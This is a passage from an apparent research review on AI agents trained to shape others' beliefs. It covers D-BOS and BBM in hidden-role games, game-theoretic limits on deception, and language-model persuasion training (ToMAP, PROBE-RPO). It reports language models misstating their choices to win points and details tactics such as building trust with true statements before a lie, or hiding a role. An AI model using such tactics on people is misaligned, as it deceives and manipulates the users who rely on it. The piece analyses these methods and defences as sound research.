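In the coin game, one red and three blue players move around a five-by-five grid for 30 steps and race for one coin at a time. The red player is secretly either selfish or altruistic. Whoever takes a coin gains a point. If red takes a blue coin, the blue players lose two points between them, and an altruistic red player also loses one. If a blue player takes a red coin, red loses two points.

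D-BOS gave almost no improvement here. At *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, it scored slightly lower than no shaping. At *k* = 5, it scored 0.73 higher, with a standard error of 0.85. Sane and colleagues say this is because red's role changes from one game to the next and players can signal only by moving. The first reason is doubtful, because they define a hidden-role game as one in which roles are drawn anew for each game and then held fixed, and red's role in the coin game lasts for all 30 steps.

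The scoring may be another reason. A blue player gains a point from any coin and loses nothing by taking a red one, so it should go for the coin whatever it believes about red. Red's altruism affects how hard red competes for blue coins, but hardly affects what blue should do. An agent gains nothing by changing a belief that no decision depends on, however well it does so.

### Few runs and familiar opponents

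*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even thirty can be too few when a handful of runs do far better or worse than the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of learning programs for Atari games. When researchers compared averages of five runs, a change that only added random noise looked like an improvement about half the time.

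The BBM result comes from four runs per group, and the Avalon results from three. Garcia Segura and colleagues used ten runs in their study of opponent shaping with language models, and also varied the opponents' starting habits. Running time explains part of the difference, because one run of D-BOS in Rescue the General took about two days.

The D-BOS agents faced only opponents that trained alongside them and adapted to them, and more runs would not fix this. Agents can come to depend on such partners. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small game of laser tag. Agents lost 34.2% of their reward when paired with partners from separate but otherwise identical training runs. There was no such loss in two other games, which did not require players to coordinate.

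Deception could work better or worse against unfamiliar players. A spy may have learned tricks that work only on the resistance players it trained with. But those players also spent all of training learning to beat that spy, and a newcomer would lack that practice. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their agents' strategies would carry over. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) offers a suitable way to test this. It tested game strategies against five opponents from training and five new ones, and found that some strategies had overfitted to the familiar opponents.

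The comparison also leaves out all other opponent-shaping methods, because Sane and colleagues considered them computationally infeasible in these games. One of them is Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes as scalable to more than two players, complex observations and partial views of the game. So D-BOS has outperformed a bonus for looking innocent and an agent with no shaping, but it has not yet been compared with another method that learns from the game how to influence others.

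### What D-BOS needs, and what could replace it

Sane and colleagues base their reassurance about open-ended deception on what D-BOS requires from a game. Some of these requirements are easier than others to meet elsewhere.

**The agent needs a complete list of roles.** Bayes' rule divides by a total over all the possibilities, so the agent cannot calculate a belief without knowing what they are. A game's rules provide this list. A salesperson has no such list for a customer, who might suspect greed, ignorance, a secret commission or nothing in particular.

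A language model can generate hypotheses about what somebody believes or wants. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of a situation, proposes a few hypotheses and discards the unlikely ones. It then estimates how probable the person's behaviour would be under each of the rest, and the program applies Bayes' rule to these estimates. If the answer is still uncertain, the program considers further mental states or looks further back in time, as long as the gain in certainty justifies the extra complexity. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) similarly uses a language model to generate 20 hypotheses about a simulated character's taste in food and revise them as the character chooses meals.

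Both programs infer what someone thinks but do not act to change it. A shaping agent needs the same calculation from the observer's side, though, and AutoToM can already handle beliefs about beliefs. The weakness is that the language model may fail to list one of the observer's suspicions, in which case the agent would not anticipate it. Sane and colleagues also sketch a version of D-BOS for roles that vary along a continuous scale, such as how selfish a player is, but they have not tested it.

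The agent adds up evidence about roles that stay the same throughout the game. If roles can change, old evidence loses its value. For example, if there were a 10% chance before each move that the players drew new roles, a belief in "red" of 0.06 would rise to 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.074 before the observer saw anything new, and the benefit of having chopped a tree would gradually wear off. An agent could include this drift in its model without much difficulty.

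Requiring the hidden information to stay fixed throughout the game excludes fewer cases than any of the other requirements. For example, a seller's lowest acceptable price usually stays the same during a negotiation, as does a salesperson's commission.

**Policies for every role.** To work out what a vote reveals, the agent must know how likely a spy and a loyal player would each be to cast it. In the D-BOS experiments, all players share one network that takes the role as an input, so the software can find out what a loyal player would do by changing that input. An agent dealing with real salespeople would have no such network to predict how honest and dishonest ones behave.

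Records of behaviour could take its place. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes research in which neural networks learn to predict other agents directly from those agents' past actions. Many of these networks make predictions without an explicit belief that software could alter and carry forward, but some recent ones include one.

This substitution would disable the D-BOS gradient. The gradient works by changing the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, and it can change them only because they come from the agent's own policy. If they came from records of other people, changing the policy would not affect them, and the gradient would be zero. The agent could instead predict the belief that would follow from each possible action, use the critic to estimate how valuable that belief would be, and learn to choose the best action by ordinary reinforcement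 learning. That would amount to BBM with a learned value in place of its fixed bonus.

**Other players' viewpoints.** Estimated mode needs the observers' actual views, but only during training. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) showed that an agent trained this way can model others from its own observations after training. D-BOS also works without this data, in canonical mode, but its advantage in Avalon is then too small to distinguish from chance.

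An agent can learn to influence people from recordings of what they do, even though nobody can directly record what they believe. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents for the cooking game Overcooked entirely on recordings of people playing with one another. They used 20 recordings of ordinary play and five in which one player had a secret side task. The agents then played with ten people.

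In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate next to its partner and walk away, and the partner then picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody does this in the recordings, but some players leave plates on counters and others pick up nearby plates, and the agent combined the two. In another experiment, an agent blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner switched to tomatoes, which earned more. When paired with a scripted partner that always went for onions, this agent did no better than the other agents, so its advantage with people came from influencing them.

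That agent had no list of roles and no access to its partners' policies or views. It estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves and updated the estimate as the strategy changed. However, it influenced behaviour rather than beliefs, and it had no secret to protect. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective would steer people towards that objective.

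**These methods need observers who update their beliefs as the model predicts.** People depart from Bayes' rule in a regular way. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, in experiments and in sports betting markets. An agent that assumed people were perfect reasoners would overestimate how much one glaring mistake shifts their beliefs and underestimate the effect of a series of slightly odd remarks.

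The agent's designers could correct for this. D-BOS has an optional setting, called a temperature, that weakens all evidence by the same amount. At a temperature of 2, an approach to the general raises the belief in "red" from 0.2 to 0.38 instead of 0.6. To match how people update their beliefs, the setting would have to strengthen weak evidence and weaken only strong evidence. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* suggests that the right correction also depends on which features of a situation people pay attention to, so an agent would have to learn it from data on its particular audience. If researchers can measure a bias, a shaping agent can allow for it and perhaps exploit it.

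Observers that learn are harder to deceive. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent an agent across a large grid 400 times in a row while an observer tried to guess which of five places it was heading for. The observer guessed after seeing about half of each route, then trained on the whole route and the true destination. A deceptive planner that kept taking similar routes did well at first, but the observer soon recognised the pattern. Adjusting after every trip did not solve the problem, because the agents were always responding to an observer that had since improved.

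Cao and colleagues then trained an agent to anticipate how the observer would learn, an approach similar to LOLA's. The agent kept varying its routes, which made its trips slightly longer, and it kept the observer's belief in the true destination lower than any other method did. But when they added pirates that chased the agent to wherever the observer expected it to go, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the increase was slower for the anticipating agent. That agent also received the observer's prediction after every trip, which a real deceiver might not.

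### What any belief-shaping agent needs

D-BOS requires the fixed list of roles and the shared policy network, and its estimated mode also requires the observers' recorded views. Other methods can do without all three. Work on opponent shaping has already removed a similar requirement. LOLA needed full access to its opponent's learning algorithm, which would have been reassuring if every method had needed it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* instead lets an agent learn over many repeated games how its play affects what the opponent does later.

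Other limits would apply to any agent. An observer must be able to see the action, or at least its results, and think it is relevant to the question. The observer's choices must also depend on the answer, and in the coin game they barely did. The agent needs feedback on whether its influence helped it, or at least records of similar situations to learn from.

Deception also requires an observer whose expectations of the agent are wrong or out of date, because the agent can at best hide its role from a perfectly informed observer. D-BOS calculates its gradient as if observers always knew the agent's latest policy, so under that assumption it should be better at concealment than at deception. The observers in Avalon and Rescue the General had millions of steps to learn the agent's habits, but a person meeting such an agent for the first time has had no chance to learn them.

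## Which rules of a game make deception harder or pointless?

Suppose a blue player in Rescue the General knows exactly how red players and everyone else behave, and sees everything the red player does. Red can still mislead this player in a single game. In the running example, red chops wood or waits 40% of the time, and either action lowers the observer's belief that the player is red. But averaged over many games, weighted by how often red takes each action, the belief rises from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.405.

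The BBM bonus also averages out against red. Weighting the bonuses for approaching, chopping and waiting by how often red does each gives

0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 1.22 + 0.3 × 0.43 = −0.41

No red policy can make this average positive if the observer knows the policy. Let *r*(*a*) be the probability that a red player takes action *a*, and *m*(*a*) the probability of seeing that action from a player of unknown role. The Bayes factor for "red" is *r*(*a*)/*m*(*a*), and the average of its logarithm over red's actions is

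Σ *r*(*a*) × ln[*r*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *r* and *m*, a standard measure of how easily an observer can tell data from two sources apart. It can't be negative, because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1. Setting *x* to *m*(*a*)/*r*(*a*) shows that the average of ln[*m*(*a*)/*r*(*a*)] is at most Σ*m*(*a*) − Σ*r*(*a*), which is 1 − 1 = 0. Inverting the fraction changes the sign, so the sum is at least 0. It is zero only if red behaves like everyone else.

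Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove this for any number of possibilities and trace it to Alan Turing. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded to show five on one throw in five. If it is loaded, a single throw has a 0.8 chance of lowering her belief to 0.096 and a 0.2 chance of raising it to 0.118, so her belief after the throw averages slightly above 0.1. An observer's belief can thus move away from the truth most of the time and still move toward it on average, because the wrong moves are small.

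Large errors in belief must be rare. Francetich and Kreps's bound implies that a belief in "red" that starts at 0.2 falls below 0.01 in at most 35% of games with a red player. The average of *m*(*a*)/*r*(*a*) over red's actions is at most 1, which gives a tighter limit. The belief can fall to a twentieth of its starting value in at most 5% of these games.

In BBM, Aitchison and colleagues assumed that observers update by Bayes' rule and know the policy for every role, although they partly relaxed the second assumption. If both assumptions held and observers also judged correctly what red could see, the average bonus could never exceed zero, so red can gain on average only when observers get something wrong.

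Suppose red starts behaving like everyone else while the observer still expects it to hunt for the general. Red's bonus then averages +0.59 per move, and the observer's belief falls to about 0.15 after one move. This gain ends once the observer learns of the change, and the observer is then ignorant but no longer misled.

### Two gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee covers the observer's belief in the exact truth but, as Hart and Rinott (2020) point out in *Posterior Probabilities*, not in every broader true statement. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be harmless, openly hostile or quietly hostile. Harmless and quietly hostile players always chop wood, and openly hostile players never do. If the stranger is quietly hostile and chops wood, the observer's belief in "quietly hostile" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, as the theorem requires. But the observer's belief that the stranger is hostile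 at all always falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

This could matter a good deal outside games. People who wonder whether an assistant is working against them may care little about which kind of bad assistant it would be. But if they mostly imagine crude scams, a polite and patient manipulator will look safer because it doesn't fit that picture.

The observer must also have considered the truth as a possibility beforehand. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its starting probability, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the observer sees. In a game with a known set of roles, every player has the full list. Sane and colleagues cite the fixed list as a limit on D-BOS, but it also protects the observer, and that protection disappears in open-ended settings.

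### What a prosecutor gains from a rational judge

A belief that is right on average can still lead to many wrong decisions. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who wants convictions regardless of guilt, chooses what kind of investigation to run. The judge knows that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly.

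Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one, the judge convicts only the 30 guilty people. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people. The judge does so knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

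The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as it must be. The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, no better than acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. This isn't deception in the sense used here, because the prosecutor knows no more about each defendant than the judge does.

A red player knows its own role and can use the same trick. Suppose blue players avoid anyone they think has more than a 0.1 chance of being red. If red copies everyone else, blue's belief that it is red stays at 0.2, and blue always avoids it. If red instead approaches the general 61% of the time, chops 17% and waits 22%, then chopping and waiting each bring that belief just below 0.1. Blue now trusts red in 39% of cases, even though blue knows red's policy and its beliefs are right on average. Copying the other players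 keeps blue's average belief lowest, but when blue's decision depends on a threshold, red gains more trust by being obvious most of the time.

This works only if red sticks to its policy. In any single game red would rather chop, and a blue player who expected that would no longer find chopping reassuring. The law binds the prosecutor to the chosen investigation. A trained agent may be bound because its policy is frozen, so it cannot switch to always chopping when a game begins.

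Kamenica and Gentzkow find that persuasion depends on how the receiver acts on a belief. In their example, the prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. If the court instead fined each defendant in proportion to that probability, and the prosecutor wanted to maximize total fines, no choice of investigation would help, because the average probability would still be 0.3. Graded responses can remove the incentive to shape beliefs, although many decisions, such as whether to buy a house, are hard to grade.

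*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this theory to train language models to persuade, but without one of its safeguards. The persuading model receives the true state of affairs before it writes, and nothing binds it to an honest procedure chosen in advance. The receiving model also stays fixed during training, so it can't adapt to the persuader's habits. In that setting, a higher reward could come from selective honesty or from false statements.

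### Shared interests

Players with the same interests have no reason to deceive each other. In economics, "cheap talk" means messages that nobody can check and that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when interests differ, the sender of such messages can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

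For example, a mechanic might know how much work a car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely. The customer wants to buy exactly that much, and the mechanic wants the customer to buy 0.1 more. Each player's loss is the squared difference between the amount bought and the amount they want. If the customer believed any exact figure the mechanic gave, the mechanic would add 0.1 to the true amount. The customer would then learn to subtract 0.1, and the mechanic would add more.

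The customer can still trust two vague messages. "A little" means the car needs less than 0.3, and the customer buys 0.15, the middle of that range. "A lot" means it needs more than 0.3, and the customer buys 0.65. If the car needs exactly 0.3, the mechanic wants the customer to buy 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits the mechanic equally well. The mechanic prefers "a little" if the car needs less than 0.3 and "a lot" if it needs more.

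With a bias of *b*, the mechanic is indifferent at each boundary only if the range above it is 4*b* longer than the range below it. If there are two ranges, the lower one has length ½ − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. A third range would not fit at that bias, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the total length of 1. When *b* reaches 0.25, the lower range shrinks to nothing and no message carries any information.

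Shared interests therefore remove the incentive to deceive but not the ability. When interests differ, a customer who knows the bias can also remove the mechanic's ability to deceive by refusing to believe precise claims. But when the bias is small, this defence leads to larger errors than trust does. The two-message customer has an average squared error of about 0.031, compared with 0.01 for a trusting customer who always buys 0.1 too much. However, a trusting customer has no protection if the bias turns out to be 0.5.

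People seem to fall between these two extremes. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), senders revealed less when their interests differed more from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but their messages were consistently more informative than predicted. This helps receivers as long as the sender is a person with some reluctance to lie. A program trained only on reward may lack this reluctance, and it may interact with people who are used to senders who have it.

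Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when a sender can commit to an investigation, bringing its preferences closer to the receiver's can make it communicate less.

### Evidence that others can check

The opposite of cheap talk is a claim that comes with proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces research on such claims to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 studied senders who can withhold information but can't lie about it.

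Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, one of each, and each seller can show a certificate of quality. If nobody shows one, buyers pay for the average quality, 5.5, so the sellers with 6 or more prefer to show theirs. The average among the remaining five is 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 show theirs too. The average then falls to 2, so the seller with 3 does the same, and finally the seller with 2. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer that quality from the silence.

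Deception in Avalon would also be pointless if players could show their role cards. The three loyal players would show theirs at once, and the two who refused would be the spies.

Verifiable evidence makes it impossible to lie about whatever it covers. It removes the benefit of staying silent only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate and take silence as bad news. If half of the sellers at each quality level had no certificate, a silent seller might be honest but unable to prove the quality of their goods. Sellers with certificates for quality 1 to 4 would then stay silent too, and buyers would pay any silent seller about 4.6, which would benefit the seller of the worst goods most.

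A sender who controls what evidence exists can also get around a disclosure rule by choosing which tests to run, as the prosecutor does. The prosecutor reports every result truthfully, yet half of the convictions in that example are wrong. A rule that requires honest disclosure therefore needs to cover which tests people run as well as which results they publish.

### Seeing everything

Under full observability, every player sees the same events, so no one can lie about them. Aitchison and colleagues note that this also rules out the trick with the shot fired east, because players agree on everything that has happened.

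But roles and intentions remain hidden, and players still have an incentive to misrepresent them. Spies can win at Avalon even though the players share nearly all their other information.

An observer doesn't need to see everything, either. Francetich and Kreps's proof applies to any signal, however partial, as long as the observer knows how likely each signal is under each possibility. A blue player that sees a quarter of the map and allows for what it might be missing will learn slowly, but nobody can mislead it on average. Allowing for missing information is hard, though, because it requires a model of everything red might have done out of sight, and any error in that model gives red a chance to mislead blue.

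### Playing again

If players meet repeatedly, the victim of a lie can punish the liar later. Suppose an agent gains 10 points now by lying, but loses 1 point in every later round if the lie is discovered. With the 1% per-round discount on future points used to train the BBM agents, those losses add up to 99 points, so lying is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 10%. With a 10% discount, the losses would add up to only 9 points, and the agent would lie even if discovery were certain.

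Punishment thus weakens the incentive to deceive but not the ability. It works only if the victim eventually learns the truth, can recognise the same agent later and has something to withhold from it. An agent trained under this rule has reason to avoid only the lies with more than a 10% chance of discovery, so the lies it still tells are the hardest to catch.

Repetition can make a deceiver more effective. Hart and Rinott describe a standard model of reputation, in which a player may be of a type that always behaves in one fixed way. If another type imitates it, observers become more confident, on average, that they are dealing with the fixed type. For example, suppose a client gives even odds that an adviser is always honest, and expects a dishonest adviser to lie one time in five. After ten true statements, the client's belief that the adviser is honest rises to 0.90. A dishonest adviser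 gains the same trust by telling the truth ten times so that the client will believe a lie the eleventh time. Whether the client is better off overall depends on how much harm that lie does.

The client makes the mistake described at the start of this section, expecting a dishonest adviser to lie at a steady rate when this one saves its lies for later. A client who expected a dishonest adviser to wait before lying would learn nothing about the adviser's honesty from ten true statements.

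### Do payoffs change what language models say?

These arguments assume that players respond to incentives. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether language models do, using 18 models and simple games with two choices, A and B. The prompt told the model to earn as many points as possible for itself and did not mention deception. The model chose in secret, then wrote a message in its own words to the other player, who then chose.

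In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model got 20 points if the players' choices matched, and the other player got 20 if they differed. The model therefore gained if the other player believed a false statement about its choice. Taylor and Bergen compared this with a game in which nobody could score, and with Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating. In another version of Matching Pennies, the other player chose before the message arrived, so a lie could not help. A final version added the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong".

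Each model played each version 144 times. Human raters and another language model judged which choice each message stated, without knowing which version it came from. A game counted as deceptive if the message clearly stated the choice that the model had not made. These are the percentages for six of the models:

| Model | Matching Pennies | No points at stake | Stag Hunt | Message too late to matter | Reminder about lying |
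|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28 | 7 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 3 | 24 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49 | 22 | 42 | 17 | 40 |

Payoffs affected how often models misstated their choices. Eleven of the 18 models did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than when no points were at stake, and 11 did so more often when the message could still affect the outcome than when it could not. But Llama 3 70B still misstated its choice in 17% of the games in which this could not help it.

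Shared interests did less to make models truthful than the theory suggests. Only four models were significantly more truthful in Stag Hunt than in Matching Pennies. When models misstated their choice in Stag Hunt, they usually announced the risky cooperative option and then took the safe one (244 cases, compared with 66 of the reverse). That makes some sense for a player who would like to cooperate but doubts that the other player will. Matching payoffs may therefore make players truthful only if they also trust each other.

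The rates are also well below those of a purely selfish player, which would lie every time to the trusting listener that Taylor and Bergen assume. Against a fully rational listener, such a player would lie half the time, so that its messages carried no information. Llama 3 70B came close to that figure, but this could equally reflect careless messages or careful strategy. In a follow-up test, the researchers told this model that the other player could also see the payoffs, and it misstated its choice significantly less often. This fits the idea that deception is less useful against an informed observer, though the test involved only one model and one added sentence.

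The reminder about lying significantly reduced misstatements in eight of the 18 models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo and barely affected Llama 3 70B. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to respond more strongly to whether a lie would be useful, and versions trained to reason at length misstated their choices more in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions did. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. If the link with reasoning ability holds, payoffs should affect current models more, so choosing the payoffs carefully becomes more important.

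### What a designer can impose

The most direct place to start is with incentives, because the developer of a deployed system controls its training reward. A shopping assistant rewarded for each sale, like a mechanic paid for each repair, has an incentive to recommend things the customer doesn't need. Rewarding it for purchases that customers keep and remain happy with would reduce this bias but probably not eliminate it, since customers may be happy only because they never learned about a better product. This approach doesn't work in negotiation, where the seller's software is supposed to seek a higher price than the buyer wants, and no choice of reward for the seller will give the two sides the same interests.

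Verifiable evidence is feasible when the relevant facts are recorded. A developer can make the assistant show the prices it compared, its sources and any commission it stands to earn. To prevent the prosecutor's trick of choosing which tests to run, somebody other than the assistant should decide in advance which comparisons it must make. Users also need to know that this evidence always exists, so that they become suspicious if a price list is missing.

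A developer can log every message and action, which lets auditors see nearly everything that happened, but not why the system acted as it did. Most users will never read the logs, so logging protects them mainly by making later punishment possible.

Punishment for deception has to fall on the company, since a program that has finished training loses nothing when a customer leaves. Somebody who uses an assistant once can't punish the company, but thousands of users can if their complaints go to the same place. Punishment also requires a lasting identity, since it would not work if a company could close a service with a bad record and reopen it under another name.

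No developer can make users hold an accurate model of the assistant, but testing can supply part of one. Suppose the product that pays commission is the best choice half of the time, and testers find that the assistant recommends it in 90% of those cases and in 60% of the others. A user who knows these figures should give a recommendation of that product a 0.6 chance of being right, however confident it sounds. The figures apply only to the version that was tested. After an update, a user who relies on them may have an outdated model of the assistant, like a blue player who still expects red to hunt for the general.

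## Do rewards for changing beliefs work in open conversation?

Sane and colleagues did not test their claim that D-BOS stays within fixed games, but other researchers have trained language models with the same kind of reward, given for changing a listener's beliefs, in conversations where both sides can write whatever they like. These systems work differently from D-BOS, and most reward agreement whether or not the listener's final belief is true.

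### Paying for a change of mind

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to persuade another language model of claims it initially opposed. The claims were controversial ones from online debates, so most had no agreed answer.

After each exchange, the software asked the listener how strongly it agreed with the claim and with the opposite claim, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It asked about both because language models sometimes agree with a claim and its opposite. It then combined the answers into a score between 0 and 1:

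agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A listener who rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has an agreement score of 0.25. If the next message brings both ratings to 2, the score rises to 0.5. That removes a third of the remaining disagreement, so the persuader's reward is 0.33. If agreement falls, the persuader receives a penalty equal to the fraction of the earlier agreement that was lost. BBM also rewards proportional changes in belief.

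ToMAP also gives the persuader a model of its listener. The persuader first lists likely objections to the claim, and a separate network predicts from the conversation how strongly the listener holds each one. Han and colleagues trained two persuaders against one listener and then tried them on two others. These are the average shifts in agreement, in percentage points, after three turns each:

| Persuader | Listener | Untrained | Trained on the reward | Trained with ToMAP |
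|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B (used in training) | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The reward clearly works in free text, and most of what the persuaders learned carried over to new listeners. The exception is the Qwen persuader with Phi-4. Training on the reward alone made it less persuasive than it was before training, and ToMAP only brought it back to about where it started.

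The persuader did about as well with predictions of the listener's opinions as with the real ones. When Han and colleagues gave the Qwen persuader the listener's actual attitude to each objection, its average shift was 19.4 points, compared with 19.2 using predictions. With the list of objections but no attitudes, the shift was only 11.9, less than that of the persuader trained on the reward alone. ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. By the tenth turn, the Qwen persuader with ToMAP was more than ten points ahead of the one trained on the reward alone, which had stopped making progress after about three turns.

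These results all rely on the listener's self-reports. As a check, human experts read 100 of the conversations and rated the listener's final attitude on the same five-point scale. Their rating matched the listener's own in 78% of cases.

### A smaller effect

Cheng and You, who based their training on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, found smaller gains. Their listener chose one of seven positions, from strongly opposing a claim to strongly supporting it. The persuader's reward depended on that position, not on whether the claim was true.

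In three-round arguments, training raised a small Llama model's average effect on the listener used in training from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. That gain is equivalent to moving one more listener in six by one point. With a single message, the trained model had almost no effect on this listener. Training also increased the model's effect on two listeners not used in its training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points for one and from 0.80 to 0.86 for the other.

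The choice of listener mattered far more than the training did. The untrained persuader moved one of the new listeners over six times as far as it moved the training listener. General ability also mattered more than the training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the training listener by 1.27 points.

Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion that leaves listeners better off. They had a language model classify the messages, and citing evidence was among the most common strategies, though cited evidence can be false.

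### PROBE-RPO: asking the listener after every turn

Persuaders often want to change someone's opinion to get something else, such as a sale. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore built conversations that end in a decision. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer asks a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that the doctor helped to pioneer. A language model plays the doctor, whose hidden motives the persuader has to work out from the conversation.

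Their method, PROBE-RPO, measures the listener's attitude after every reply. The software copies the conversation and puts three yes/no questions to the listener in the copy:

- Has the persuader understood what really worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than I was before?

For each question, the software subtracts the listener's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes", which gives a score between −1 and 1. It averages the three scores and rewards the persuader with half of the change in this average since the previous turn. Then it deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation.

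In one test conversation, a lab manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The scientist dislikes being pressured. Two turns of questions and reframing earn the manager almost no reward. The manager then proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The first and third scores rise from nearly −1 to about 1, the second rises from −1 to −0.64, and the manager earns a reward of 0.72 for the turn. The manager earns another 0.24 for leaving the terms to the scientist, who soon accepts.

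Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the last score and the first, so the persuader can't increase its total by prolonging the conversation. BBM's bonuses add up in a similar way. PROBE-RPO also rewards the outcome, giving 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if it accepts subject to one last check, −1 if it doesn't decide and −3 if it refuses. A separate language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the persuader's strategy.

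Liu and colleagues tested each version on 120 new scenarios. The last row of the table shows the best of the models that received instructions but no training for the task:

| Persuader | Accepts | Accepts subject to a check | No decision | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Rewarded for the outcome | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded for outcome and strategy | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
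| Rewarded for belief change alone | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO (all three rewards) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions only | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

Adding the belief reward raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5%. The choice of scenarios can't explain a gap that large, but it comes from only one training run of each version. The version without the belief reward may also have had room to improve, since its acceptance rate rose from 21.7% to 35.8% between the two points in training at which Liu and colleagues tested it.

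### Why belief change alone reached only 19.2%

The persuader rewarded only for belief change changed the listener's attitude. If both kinds of acceptance count, it succeeded in 56.7% of conversations, about the same as the version rewarded for outcome and strategy (56.6%). But the listener usually stopped short of full agreement.

The belief reward gave the agent little incentive to move a listener from conditional to full acceptance. Nearly all of the listener's change in attitude has already happened by the time it accepts subject to a check. During PROBE-RPO's training, the belief reward averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. The outcome reward differs by 2 points between these two endings.

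The messages linked to acceptance also differed from those that earned the most belief reward. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and when, had the strongest link to acceptance but earned the least belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the most belief reward but had no clear link to acceptance. PROBE-RPO learned to use both, asking questions first and then moving on to plans and requests for a decision.

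BBM has the same weakness. D-BOS addresses it by learning the value of each belief, whereas Liu and colleagues set the balance between belief and outcome by hand. This balance was easy to get wrong: when they doubled the weight on belief change, listeners ended up just as favourable on average but accepted only 30.0% of the time. The doubled weight gave higher acceptance during training, so a developer who looked only at training results would have chosen the worse setting.

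### New listeners and old requirements

PROBE-RPO was trained against a single listener model. On 60 of the test scenarios, that listener accepted 52% of the time. Two listeners not used in training, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 75% and 45% of the time, respectively. The best untrained persuaders achieved acceptance rates of 38% and 28% with the same two listeners.

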